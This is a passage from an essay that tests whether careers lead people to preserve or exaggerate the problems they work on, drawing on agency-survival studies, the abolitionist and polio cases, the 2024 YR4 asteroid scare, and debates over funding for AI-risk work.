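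This bureau does too much about its problem, making smuggling harder than an efficient bureau would, so the model doesn't support the idea that a department leaves its problem unsolved in order to survive. But if we drop the assumption that the legislature knows what the service is worth, the model does show why a department might gain from raising alarm. If the bureau could persuade the legislature that every patrol was worth $20,000 more than it was, the same arithmetic would give 120 patrols and a budget of $7.2 million, 50% more than before. Legislators can check the bureau's claims against some experience of smuggling, but they have no experience of human extinction and would have to rely more on experts.

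Niskanen later changed his mind and came to think that bureaus maximise the discretionary part of their budget, which is the money left over after paying the lowest possible cost of their work. Such a bureau might produce the right amount at too high a price, with more comfortable offices and more staff than it needs.

Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet, made the stronger claim: "Institutions will try to preserve the problem to which they are the solution." Kevin Kelly named this principle after him in *The Shirky Principle*, a post on his blog, The Technium. Kelly's own version is milder. He says institutions often preserve the problem "inadvertently", because they have become so devoted to one way of solving it. His version fits motivated reasoning better, since people can reason that way without planning to.

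Kelly's example is trade unions, which began as a way to counter the power of management. He argues that companies now feel they need managers to offset the unions, so each sustains the other. This is hard to believe, because companies without unions have managers too. Kelly also gives no way to tell an institution that preserves a problem from one that is failing to solve a hard problem. Both would look the same from outside and would probably ask for more money.

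### How long agencies last

Many political scientists used to think that government agencies, once created, lasted more or less for ever. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman listed 175 organisations that existed in the US federal government in 1923 and found that only 27 of them, about 15%, had gone by 1973. He acknowledged that his choice of organisations was biased "heavily in favor of continuity" (quoted in Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, 2010).

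By contrast, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that in a sample of 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the last day of 1997. That is 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article gives 62%.

The two men were counting different things. Kaufman began with organisations that were already running in 1923, so many had survived the early years in which agencies most often close. If Congress created an agency in 1930 and abolished it in 1940, it never entered his figures at all. He also looked only inside the executive departments, where agencies may be safer than they are outside. Lewis followed each agency from its creation, and included independent ones. (He left out research institutions, which are the closest thing in government to an existential-risk institute.)

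Agencies do seem most likely to close in their early years. Boin and colleagues traced 63 organisations that the federal government set up during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936. Just over half lasted no more than 12 years, but 16 still existed in 2007. The eight that handed out emergency relief lasted about eight years on average, compared with 31 for the others. We would expect this if relief agencies closed once the Depression ended, though an average can't show why any particular agency closed.

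Lewis attributes most closures to politics. An agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The risk more than tripled when one party had controlled the presidency and Congress at the agency's creation and the other party now controlled both. Lewis describes how Eisenhower's agriculture secretary closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics after its cotton price forecasts upset members of Congress and its survey of a Mississippi community angered Southern conservatives. Officials who have watched this happen have a reason to avoid upsetting whoever funds them. They might play up a danger that worries Congress, or play down one that Congress would prefer not to hear about.

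To reach his 59%, Lewis counted an agency as dead if it lost its name, its place in the government and some of its functions. Another agency usually took over much of the work, and staff could move and carry on as before, so the figure doesn't measure how often the government solved the problem an agency worked on. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for instance, it created a Surface Transportation Board to do what was left of the commission's job.

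An institution's long life is just as hard to interpret. A fire brigade is permanent because buildings keep catching fire. The Federal Helium Reserve would be a better example for Guzey. The government created it in the 1920s to supply a fleet of airships, and it was still operating when Congress moved to abolish it in 1995, decades after it had outlived that purpose. But nobody kept airships flying to protect the reserve, and Shirky's sentence would require something like that.

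### The abolitionists' vote

Guzey writes that an anti-capitalist needs capitalism and an anti-communist needs communism. This is trivially true, since nobody can campaign against something that isn't there. But his argument also requires that people who have devoted their lives to a cause will avoid winning, or will refuse to notice when they have won.

William Lloyd Garrison had fought slavery for about 35 years. He had edited an abolitionist weekly, the *Liberator*, since 1831 and helped found the American Anti-Slavery Society in 1833. In May 1865, the Civil War was ending and the states were ratifying the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. At the society's annual meeting in New York that month, Garrison asked it to dissolve. He said it would be "an absurdity" to keep up an anti-slavery society once slavery was dead.

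The delegates voted 118 to 48 against William Lloyd Garrison's proposal to disband the American Anti-Slavery Society, according to the Frederick Douglass Papers Project's *In What New Skin Will the Old Snake Come Forth?*. They then chose him as president for another year, and the nomination met with "tumultuous applause", according to The Liberator Files' *June 2, 1865*, but he declined. He closed his newspaper the same year. In January 1866 he made the same proposal to the Massachusetts Anti-Slavery Society and lost again, according to Osborne's *In Boston, the Massachusetts Anti-Slavery Society rejects a proposal to disband*.

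Those 118 delegates might be an example of people who couldn't give up a cause. Wendell Phillips, who led them, wanted the society to continue until the freedom of black Americans was "beyond peril". That goal is much more open-ended than abolishing slavery, and an organisation that can redefine its problem in this way never has to finish.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in 1838 and later worked for the society as a paid agent, answered this objection in a speech. "Slavery is not abolished until the black man has the ballot," he said. He said the wider goal was an old one, since more than twenty years earlier the society had sent him to Rhode Island to fight a proposed state constitution because it contained the word "white", and everybody had called that anti-slavery work. He then listed what Southern legislatures could still do once the amendment was law. They could refuse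 to hear black witnesses in court, so a white man who attacked a black family at home would go free if nobody white had seen him. They could also stop black people from carrying guns or holding meetings.

Douglass's predictions about the legislatures came true within months. That November Mississippi forbade most freed people to keep guns without a licence, and other Southern states soon passed harsh codes of their own. Douglass was one of the main speakers for carrying on, though he had no great attachment to the society. Garrison had remarked that it was odd to hear him defend it, because he had long doubted that it was much use.

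Phillips took over as president. A biographical essay on House Divided, a history site at Dickinson College, describes the society as "much depleted" in the five years he led it. Then the Fifteenth Amendment barred the states from denying anyone the vote because of race, and the society's executive committee decided that its work was over. Members met for the last time on 9 April 1870. The Frederick Douglass Papers Project's *A Reform Absolutely Complete* reports that they were in such good spirits that the *New York Herald* compared the occasion to an Irish wake.

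The people who had refused to stop in 1865 stopped five years later, when they got roughly what Douglass had asked for. If they made a mistake, it was probably stopping too soon, since by the early twentieth century Southern states had taken the vote away from most of their black citizens.

Garrison's behaviour is hard to reconcile with the claim that people believe what they must believe. Few people had built more of their lives around fighting slavery, yet he was among the first to say that slavery was finished. It may have helped that he was 59 and could retire. At 35, he would have found it harder to answer Guzey's question about what Yudkowsky would do with his life.

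### After the goal is won or lost

The Townsend movement had a less satisfying end. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a doctor in California, proposed that the government pay Americans over 60 $200 a month if they stopped working and spent the money within the month. Clubs supporting the plan spread across the country. In 1935 Congress passed the Social Security Act, with much smaller pensions, and the economy recovered during the Second World War. The clubs lost nearly all their members.

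The sociologist Sheldon Messinger studied what remained of the Townsend movement in a 1955 article, *Organizational Transformation*. He found that by then the leaders spent much of their effort on keeping the organisation alive. They sold vitamins and other products under the Townsend name, and the clubs attracted members with card games and dances. Townsend himself kept promoting his plan for the rest of his life.

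This is the best evidence here for part of what Guzey says, since the movement's leaders plainly wanted it to continue after its time had passed. But they were preserving a remedy for poverty in old age. Selling vitamins didn't make old people poorer, and if the movement affected that poverty at all, it probably reduced it by pressing Congress to pass some kind of pension.

A more successful organisation can face the same difficulty. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, better known as the March of Dimes after its fundraising campaign, in 1938. It had paid staff and thousands of local chapters, all devoted to one disease. The foundation paid for much of Jonas Salk's research and then for the enormous field trial that showed in 1955 that his polio vaccine worked. That is not what we would expect if people whose careers depend on a problem try to protect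 it.

In 1958 the foundation announced that it would turn to other problems, above all birth defects, and it still works on the health of mothers and babies. Sociologists call it goal succession when an organisation achieves or loses its first purpose and adopts a new one. David Sills, who had studied the foundation's volunteers in the 1950s, made the foundation one of the standard examples.

Goal succession weakens the argument that an organisation must keep its old problem alive. The March of Dimes needed a cause that people would give money to, but it didn't have to be polio. Similarly, if researchers at an existential-risk institute became convinced that one danger was small, they could keep their offices and donors by moving to another. MIRI has changed its mission more than once without closing. The worry would then differ from Guzey's. Such an institute might be honest about the old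 danger but too quick to find a new one, because its staff would need something to work on. The new problem may also be harder to finish, as with the March of Dimes's move to birth defects, which no single vaccine will prevent.

A new goal doesn't always save an organisation, at least in government. In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) followed 142 independent federal agencies from 1933 to 2011, by which time 74 had closed. They recorded every change in the purposes that each agency listed in the government's official manual. Overall, these changes made no clear difference to whether an agency survived, but an agency that changed its purposes in the year before Congress passed a law affecting it was about seven times as likely to close. Agencies that waited until after the law seemed safer.

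The result may be weak evidence of cause and effect. An agency whose leaders see Congress losing patience has good reason to look for a new purpose, and it might have closed anyway. There were also few changes of this kind, so the sevenfold figure is rough. A private charity is freer than a federal agency to change its purpose, provided its donors agree.

The staff of the World Health Organization's smallpox programme succeeded at a task that made most of their own jobs unnecessary. The organisation began an intensified campaign in 1967, when the disease killed about two million people a year. Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, ran it from Geneva. His staff and national health services looked for outbreaks, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. The last person known to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. Teams then searched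 for more cases for two years. Finding one would have kept them in work, but they found none, and in 1980 the organisation declared smallpox eradicated.

These were paid, full-time jobs held by people who had spent a decade or more on one disease, so they contradict the McKenzie remark more directly than VaccinateCA does. But the staff could find other work. Henderson left in 1977 to become dean of a school of public health, and an epidemiologist who has finished working on one disease can usually start on another. Someone with narrower skills might have been less glad to see smallpox end.

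### How the cases ended

When the cause behind an organisation is won or lost, its members can dissolve it, take up a new goal, let it shrink, or keep the problem going. In five of these cases, the cause was won or lost.

| Organisation | What happened to its cause | What happened to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| American Anti-Slavery Society | Won abolition, then the vote | Shrank, then dissolved |
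| Smallpox programme | Eradicated the disease | Dissolved |
| VaccinateCA | Vaccine became easier to find | Dissolved |
| March of Dimes | Paid for a polio vaccine that worked | Took a new goal |
| Townsend movement | Lost ground to Social Security | Shrank, and turned to sales and social events |

Guzey complains that careers keep problems unsolved. For that to be true, organisations would have to prolong the problems they work on, and none of the five clearly did. The Admiralty and the Colonial Office don't support his claim either. They grew while the navy and the empire shrank, but Parkinson never suggested that their officials had caused trouble at sea or in the colonies to justify the extra staff.

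His complaint about belief requires only that people inside an organisation keep seeing a serious threat after outsiders with the same evidence have stopped. Something like this happened twice. Most of the delegates in 1865 thought that slavery could return under another name, and they were right to worry. In June 2021, McKenzie's team thought that vaccine was still too hard to find, and their funders disagreed. It isn't obvious who was right. Like the burglar-alarm salesman, the team had a stronger motive to see a problem, but they probably also knew more about it, having spent five months ringing pharmacies.

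Five cases could not settle this even if they all supported the same conclusion, because they are not a random sample. Sociologists study the March of Dimes because polio ended in the United States and people wondered what the foundation would do next. That question never comes up for an organisation that is successfully prolonging its problem, because its staff would seem to be still working hard on something difficult. A list of famous endings will therefore tend to leave out the organisations Guzey has in mind.

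People who complain about bureaucracy make the opposite selection, remembering the helium reserve and forgetting the Steamboat Inspection Service. Kaufman's method similarly missed every agency that was created and closed between his two dates. Lewis got a better answer by starting with a full list of agencies and following each one from its creation. Someone could do the same with charities and campaigns by listing all those that began in a given decade and finding out what became of each. They would also need a measure of each problem from a source other than the organisation working on it, such as a count of polio cases in hospital records. Lewis had no such measure for his 426 agencies, so his figures can show how often agencies closed but not whether any of them prolonged a problem.

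## The asteroid case and threats that can be finished

Guzey exempts asteroids from his argument because a giant one heading for Earth would be "a concrete problem", and because "nobody will build their careers around it". But astronomers have been building careers around dangerous asteroids since the 1990s, in a field called planetary defence. They search for near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets that come within about 30 million miles of Earth's orbit), work out where each one is going, and study how to push one off course. If asteroids are an exception, it must be for some other reason.

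### Careers in planetary defence

In 1995 the science committee of the US House of Representatives led a push for NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide within ten years. An impact by one of these could cause a global disaster. NASA reached the target of this search, which astronomers called the Spaceguard survey, according to *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*. In 2005 Congress set a harder target of finding 90% of the objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA missed that target, and by April 2025 it had found only about 45% of these objects, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

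The March of Dimes moved from polio to birth defects, and planetary defence has made a similar move. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) write in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that as surveys mapped the kilometre-sized objects, attention shifted to smaller and more numerous ones. They acknowledge that bodies between 10 and 100 metres wide pose no global hazard. Much of the field therefore no longer works on an existential risk. A suspicious reader could say that these astronomers had nearly finished their problem and found another involving far more objects. NASA's *National Policy and Planning* lists a 2003 study of whether to extend the search to smaller objects, two years before Congress ordered NASA to do so. But much work remains. In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said there were about 25,000 objects over 140 metres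 and that NASA had located about 40% of them, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, describes how the field's budget grew more than fortyfold in ten years. That growth came after astronomers had found most of the biggest asteroids, which is roughly what Guzey would expect. But Dreier also explains that Congress set the 2005 target without funding it, and the search progressed slowly for the next five years.

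Very few people at NASA headquarters have benefited from the growth of its asteroid programme. *NASA Asteroid Search Program Needs More Structure, Audit Finds* reports that in 2014 auditors found only one person, Lindley Johnson, running the programme full-time, although its budget had grown tenfold in five years. NASA set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, with Johnson in charge. After he retired in 2025, it had one full-time civil servant and fewer than ten part-time staff, far less growth than Parkinson described among his officials. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* adds that NASA expects planetary defence funding to drop sharply after 2027, and has planned no further missions to find or deflect asteroids after NEO Surveyor, a $1.6 billion space telescope.

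Guzey might fairly answer that he meant a single known asteroid, which people would deal with before going back to other things. But someone has to find the asteroid ten years ahead, so the project he admires would depend on people who already had the kind of job he warns against. Early discovery is not assured. In July 2019 astronomers discovered an asteroid between 60 and 130 metres wide on the same day it flew past Earth, and in 2020 they discovered another, perhaps 200 metres wide, only after it had gone by.

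### The asteroid 2024 YR4

Observers around the world send asteroid positions to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which publishes them. Three groups then separately calculate the chances of an impact and put their results online: a NASA centre in California, a European Space Agency (ESA) centre in Italy, and NEODyS, which a private Italian company runs.

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile photographed an unknown asteroid that had passed Earth two days earlier, at about twice the distance of the Moon. The telescope belongs to ATLAS, a NASA-funded survey that looks for objects on their way to Earth. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that telescopes in Arizona, Japan and Australia observed it within hours, and that it was named 2024 YR4 by that evening. All three monitoring groups soon reported a small chance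 that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The asteroid was somewhere between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city but far too small to threaten humanity.

The chance of impact rose through January. On 22 and 23 January the three groups compared their calculations, including the weight each gave to different observations. According to *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a set of slides by a NASA specialist, they agreed that small differences didn't matter but that their estimates should all cross 1% at the same time. The estimates did so on 27 January. At 1% the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a collaboration of observatories and space agencies, has to notify the United Nations. In *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), IAWN put the chance at 1.3% and warned that it could climb to a couple of tens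 of percent by April but would more likely fall back below 1%.

The network also decided in advance how it would respond to new estimates. At a meeting on 4 February, it agreed to issue another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10%, and an all-clear if it fell below 1% (IAWN, 2025).

On 18 February NASA's estimate of the chance of impact reached 3.1%, about 1 in 32, and ESA's reached 2.8%. This was the highest ever calculated for an asteroid more than 30 metres wide. Newspapers were calling the asteroid a city killer, but specialists did not use the record to frighten people. "For now I would not be worried," said Detlef Koschny, who chaired the international group that would plan a response, in Scientific American's *'City Killer' Asteroid's Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025). Davide Farnocchia told the magazine that it was too early to talk seriously about deflecting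 the asteroid.

Moonlight had stopped observations for about a week, and by the time it faded only large telescopes could see the asteroid well. New images from the Very Large Telescope in Chile then halved ESA's figure for the chance of impact within a day (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, 2025). On 24 February, with the chance down to 0.004%, IAWN issued its all-clear, the *Final Notification* (2025). Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues report in *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (2025) that on 8 March the groups formally excluded an impact with Earth in 2032.

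The asteroid could still hit the Moon. In June 2025, after observing it with the James Webb Space Telescope, NASA (2025) raised the chance of a lunar impact from 3.8% to 4.3%. The telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026, when it was too faint for any telescope on the ground. On 5 March, NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact too, predicting that the asteroid would pass about 21,200 km above the Moon's surface.

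Some journalists kept reporting the threat after specialists had dropped it. In late September 2026, *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit* (2026), on a Bangladeshi news site relaying CNN, still reported a 4.3% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon.

### Why the chance rose before it collapsed

Suppose Earth is on square 30 in a row of 100 squares. An asteroid will cross the row at square 50, but astronomers don't know that yet. At first they consider every square equally likely, so the chance of an impact is 1 in 100. New observations leave only squares 21 to 70. Earth is now one of 50 possible squares, and the chance has doubled to 2%. Better observations leave only squares 28 to 60, which makes it 1 in 33, or about 3%. The next set leaves squares 40 to 60, which excludes Earth, and the chance drops to zero.

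The same thing happens with the real distances for the Moon. Before February 2026, astronomers' prediction of where the asteroid would cross a line near the Moon had a standard deviation of 23,000 km, so there was about a two in three chance that it would cross within 23,000 km of their best guess. The asteroid would hit the Moon if it crossed within a strip 2,630 km wide that began 8,500 km from the best guess. If the possible positions follow a bell curve, about 4% of them fall in that strip, close to NASA's official 4.3%. The table shows how the chance of impact changes if the measurements improve but the best guess stays the same.

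| Standard deviation | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 23,000 km | 4% |
| 10,000 km | 6.5% |
| 5,000 km | 3% |
| 720 km | Practically zero |

The last row shows the precision that de Wit and colleagues achieved. Their new images also moved the best guess about 11,600 km further from the strip, so the real impact probability fell even more than the table shows.

Specialists can consistently report a high chance of impact and expect it to fall. If their estimates are accurate, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3% will miss. A 1% chance can also disappear without rising first. Of 100 asteroids that start at 1%, one should hit. If 3% of those that reach 3% hit, no more than about 33 of the original 100 can reach that figure. The rest are ruled out before reaching 3%, and most people never hear about them. *2024 YR4* (2026) mentions one example, 2025 FA22, an asteroid about a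 hundred metres wide whose chance of impact peaked at 1 in 8,300 before observers ruled it out.

### What the specialists had to lose

These astronomers had the world's attention and gave it up within a week, but this is weak evidence against Guzey's claim that people whose careers depend on a threat must keep believing in it. Nobody's salary depended on 2024 YR4. Governments pay for asteroid surveys because of undiscovered asteroids, and there were just as many of those after this one turned out to be harmless.

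The false alarm may even have helped the profession. ESA used the web page announcing the all-clear to promote its new Flyeye telescopes, "coming soon to protect a planet near you!" NASA's inspector general cited the episode as a reminder of how important the agency's warning system was. Astronomers can gain from a scare and from ending it promptly, since both show that their system works.

A harder test is whether asteroid researchers admit that the overall danger has shrunk. They have done so for the largest asteroids. Congress could have decided that the job was done and cut their funding, but it gave them a bigger job instead.

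### Asteroids and the weapons laboratories

Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication, criticised the asteroid scientists in *Colliding Worlds* (2007). She argued that a small group of astronomers and planetary scientists had spent about twenty years promoting the idea that an asteroid might hit Earth and destroy civilisation. Despite concerns about putting weapons in space, they repeatedly met scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's programme to shoot down Soviet missiles, to discuss how to stop an asteroid. The Cold War was ending, so weapons laboratories had good reason to look for a new enemy.

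Mellor's explanation is more about storytelling than salaries. The astronomers described asteroids in stories where technology saves the world, and she thought these stories led them towards military solutions. A scientist who starts the story with an asteroid threatening to destroy Earth soon has to include a way to blow it up.

Military and nuclear agencies still have a place in the field. The 2023 American strategy gives the agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads a part in developing ways to deflect or break up asteroids. The space journalist Leonard David quotes a proposal to make planetary defence a formal task of US Space Command. But the only method NASA has tried in space used no explosives. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit.

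Mellor's argument is better evidence that alliances can distort people's work than that they make people overestimate a danger. A group that promotes a danger with help from bomb designers may give too much thought to bombs, even if it is right about how often asteroids hit. The same scientists also campaigned for a full count of large asteroids. That would have been a strange goal if they needed the threat to stay alarming, because the count could show that no large asteroid was coming. As far as astronomers can tell, none will hit Earth in the next hundred years.

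### What makes asteroids different

Planetary defence has careers, institutes and lobbying, so a lack of careers cannot explain why its specialists were honest about the asteroid 2024 YR4. A deadline doesn't explain it either. Preachers who announce the date of the apocalypse also have a deadline, and climate scientists projected sea level fairly well without one. The possible impact date in 2032 would eventually have settled any argument about the asteroid, but the specialists changed their figures almost eight years before it.

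Measurement seems to matter more. In January 2025 observers reported new positions almost every day, many of them accurate to a tenth of an arcsecond (there are 3,600 arcseconds in a degree). Software used the positions to calculate a probability of impact. Specialists still had to judge which observations to trust, but not how worried to be.

Drug companies also measure carefully in the trials they pay for, but those trials still tend to favour their own products. The companies choose what to compare and write the conclusions. Asteroid observers publish the positions they measure, so an outsider who distrusts the official figure can recalculate it. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026), for example, recalculated the chance of impact using its own method for weighting the observations. *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk* describes another analysis, by the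 B612 Foundation, a non-profit that exists to protect Earth from asteroids. The foundation, too, told the public that the risk could quickly fall to zero.

The three official groups were not fully independent. They discussed their methods before their estimates of the impact risk crossed 1% together, so they could have talked each other into the same mistake. But a badly wrong orbit would have sent telescopes to the wrong patch of sky, and observers on several continents would have noticed.

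Asteroids therefore seem to be an exception because specialists can measure the threat and outsiders can check the result. Someone who worries about AI can measure whether a particular model deceives its users or can help make a weapon, but no set of observations lets them convert those results into a probability of human extinction.

### Threats that nobody can rule out

Garfinkel thinks the existential-risk community worries most about the risks that are hardest to analyse, and he compared climate change with AI. Climate researchers have models that have proved fairly reliable, and records of how people and other species coped with past temperature changes. For AI that pursues the wrong goals, he thought, people had to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments, guesses about how future developers would behave, and the single example of human evolution. They could also study existing systems,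 but at the time these were programs that played video games.

This pattern could appear without any bias. Suppose ten dangers each seem at first to have a 10% chance of ending in disaster, and researchers have the means to study only five. They will usually dismiss four or five of these, and about half the time they will confirm one. The other five stay at 10%. Most of the dangers people still worry about will then be ones nobody can study, even if nobody has reasoned badly or made money from any of them.

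Garfinkel accepts that worry about AI might mostly reflect how hard the risk is to study, but he doesn't think this makes the worry irrational. Someone can believe that a clearer view would probably be reassuring and still take precautions because there is a small chance that it would be terrifying. A strange noise from a gas boiler is probably nothing, but the family should still leave the house while someone checks.

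Guzey could cite the same pattern as evidence for his side. Motivated reasoning is easiest where evidence is scarce, so a career should distort beliefs most in these fields. Careers also last longer there, because nobody can prove that the problem has gone away. By contrast, an astronomer who exaggerated the danger from 2024 YR4 in February 2025 would have been proved wrong within a week.

People's estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on the probability they start with. Garfinkel says he starts with a low one and needs arguments to raise it, whereas some people who are very worried about AI seem to start near 50%. They ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, as though optimists had to produce the evidence. When there is little evidence, two people can read all of it fairly and still end up far apart. A career might influence which starting probability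 someone finds natural, and checking how well they read new papers would not detect this.

Reasonable caution and career bias can both explain why people worry about a danger today, but they lead to different reactions when the danger becomes easier to study. Cautious people should revise their estimates in response to new evidence, in most cases downward, while biased people will find reasons to keep their old ones. AI is becoming easier to study in some ways, since researchers now have systems that do long stretches of real work instead of playing games. But they can't yet examine systems far beyond human ability, which are the ones many of them fear most.

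### Work without an end

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued in 2025 that his field should stop expecting to finish its work. One of his essay's opening quotations is "Eternal vigilance is the price of liberty," from Wendell Phillips, the abolitionist who refused to disband the American Anti-Slavery Society in 1865.

Casper thinks powerful AI is more likely to spread, as other important technologies have, than to bring the single critical period many people in AI safety imagine, in which humanity either learns to control advanced AI or loses everything. Some of the people who get it will probably be reckless or malicious, and better alignment won't stop them, because it makes a system do what its operator wants. He points out that engineers have almost completely solved the alignment problem for nuclear weapons, which reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to and don't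 go off by accident. The remaining danger comes from the owners, and governments have to manage it for as long as the weapons exist. He wants the field to concentrate on stronger government agencies, more openness from companies and better preparation for disasters.

Other researchers disagreed. One replied that institutions can't enforce safe practices until somebody has invented them, and that inventing high-security laboratories was worthwhile even though some virologists still work without them. Another expected the crucial period to last a few decades at most, after which systems much smarter than people would have changed human institutions so much that today's difficulties would no longer matter. If he is right, AI safety is a very large project with an end date, rather than the ongoing job Casper thinks it is.

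Guzey could reply that a researcher who calls his own field's problem endless is doing what the essay predicts. The suspicion is reasonable, but whether the problem really is endless depends on how AI develops and who controls it.

Some of the work looks permanent, because AI companies keep releasing new models and an audit of one model can't guarantee that the next will be safe.

A permanent job isn't necessarily a sign of failure. Towns have tested their drinking water every day for generations because germs and chemicals can always get back in. But when nobody falls ill, that alone doesn't show whether the testers did their job well or the water never needed testing.

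Planetary defence can show its progress more clearly, even though the job never quite ends. Asteroids the size of 2024 YR4 hit Earth about once every 5,000 years, and someone will have to keep watching for them. But the share of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide that NASA had yet to find fell from 76% in September 2014 to 55% by April 2025. Guzey's Department of X never reports a comparable figure. Safety teams at AI companies can't report one either, at least for now, because nobody knows how many dangerous behaviours are left to find.

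## Whether money favours alarm or reassurance

Nobody can yet measure how much danger from AI remains, so critics of the people who warn about it often look at who pays them. In a 2023 essay for a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded, Marc Andreessen described a profession of AI safety experts and risk researchers who "are paid to be doomers", and told readers to treat their statements accordingly.

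Marc Andreessen borrowed a distinction from the history of Prohibition between Baptists, who wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wrong, and bootleggers, who wanted the ban because they could get rich selling alcohol illegally. He thinks anyone who takes a salary or a grant to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. The comparison fits an AI company that hopes strict rules will keep out competitors, which Andreessen also worries about. It fits a salaried campaigner less well, because bootleggers profited once the ban began, while a campaigner who wins a ban may lose their job.

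Andreessen also wrote that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives", and that readers should judge the arguments on their merits. He made an exception for people who think AI might kill everyone, because he found nothing testable in their position. But people's motives are weak evidence of whether they are right. If their claim can't be tested, the same is true of Andreessen's confidence that AI won't become dangerous, and his firm invests in AI companies.

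### The billion-dollar tally

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors and the groups they fund, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). His evidence came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of the technology industry. She had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI and existential risk, and calculated that a small circle of donors had given more than $1 billion to study or reduce the danger. The donors include Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed exchange FTX, who was convicted of fraud.

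Weiss-Blatt's total depends on what she includes. Two earlier summaries came to $500 million and $883 million. She explained in a post, preserved in the online bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, that both had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI. Adding it brought the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, so one organisation accounts for more than half of the lower total.

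Sacks called this "propaganda money", but Weiss-Blatt's map includes university laboratories as well as campaign groups, and her total covers research as well as publicity. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many ways for the poll to show what effect the donors' money had. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors talk about.

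Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) replied that science and technology had drastically improved human well-being, and that AI had enormous potential but also posed some unprecedented risks. One of its staff wrote elsewhere that the foundation was very unsure how large those risks were. If so, an applicant wouldn't need to be certain of doom to get a grant, though one who thought the risk negligible would have little reason to apply.

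The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that Sacks was still using the phrase after leaving the White House, when he was with an AI super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums). Coefficient declined to comment. The same year, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, made a much larger claim in *The $43 Billion Machine*. It describes a network of donors around effective altruism and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and says the network has already spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion.

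The second of these figures matches one in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from early 2026. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer calculated would come to $37.8 billion if the company was worth $380 billion. They can give that money to any cause. The $5.9 billion probably includes other causes too. Coefficient is a major funder of global health and farm animal welfare, and Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that it had given away about $7 billion in total by September 2026. A blog post, *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, calls the *New York Post*'s use of the Bull Moose figures deceptive.

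Weiss-Blatt's smaller total is more credible, and it isn't large for a field of this kind. Coefficient Giving points out that in 2023 alone, philanthropists gave between $9 billion and $15 billion to limit climate change. But Guzey's argument doesn't depend on a large total, because a researcher at a non-profit that relies on two or three donors has the same reason to keep them happy whether the field receives $100 million a year or $10 billion.

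### Incentives in the other direction

Two writers on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, disagreed about which side has more to gain. One said that everyone paid to work on AI safety has a reason to argue that it matters, and could think of no group with much reason to argue that it doesn't. The other was astonished, and replied that plenty of researchers enjoy building more capable systems, can get rich doing it, and would rather not consider that they might be causing harm. This writer thought their incentives were easily "10x stronger", and pointed to the tobacco, energy and meat industries, which have long argued that their products do little damage.

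The first writer answered that companies often do best by ignoring their critics. Their lobbyists talk to governments, and none of the lobbyists' arguments seemed to have reached the forums where effective altruists decide which causes deserve money. Hardly anyone in that community stood to gain by rebutting a weak argument for AI safety. The writer wanted somebody to pay people to defend positions that nobody has a financial reason to defend.

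They could both be right. The figure of ten is a guess, but the AI industry certainly has far more money than its critics. A safety researcher in Berkeley, however, spends her days with colleagues and grantmakers who share her worries, and may never meet a lobbyist. The industry's money matters more to a legislator, or to an engineer deciding where to work.

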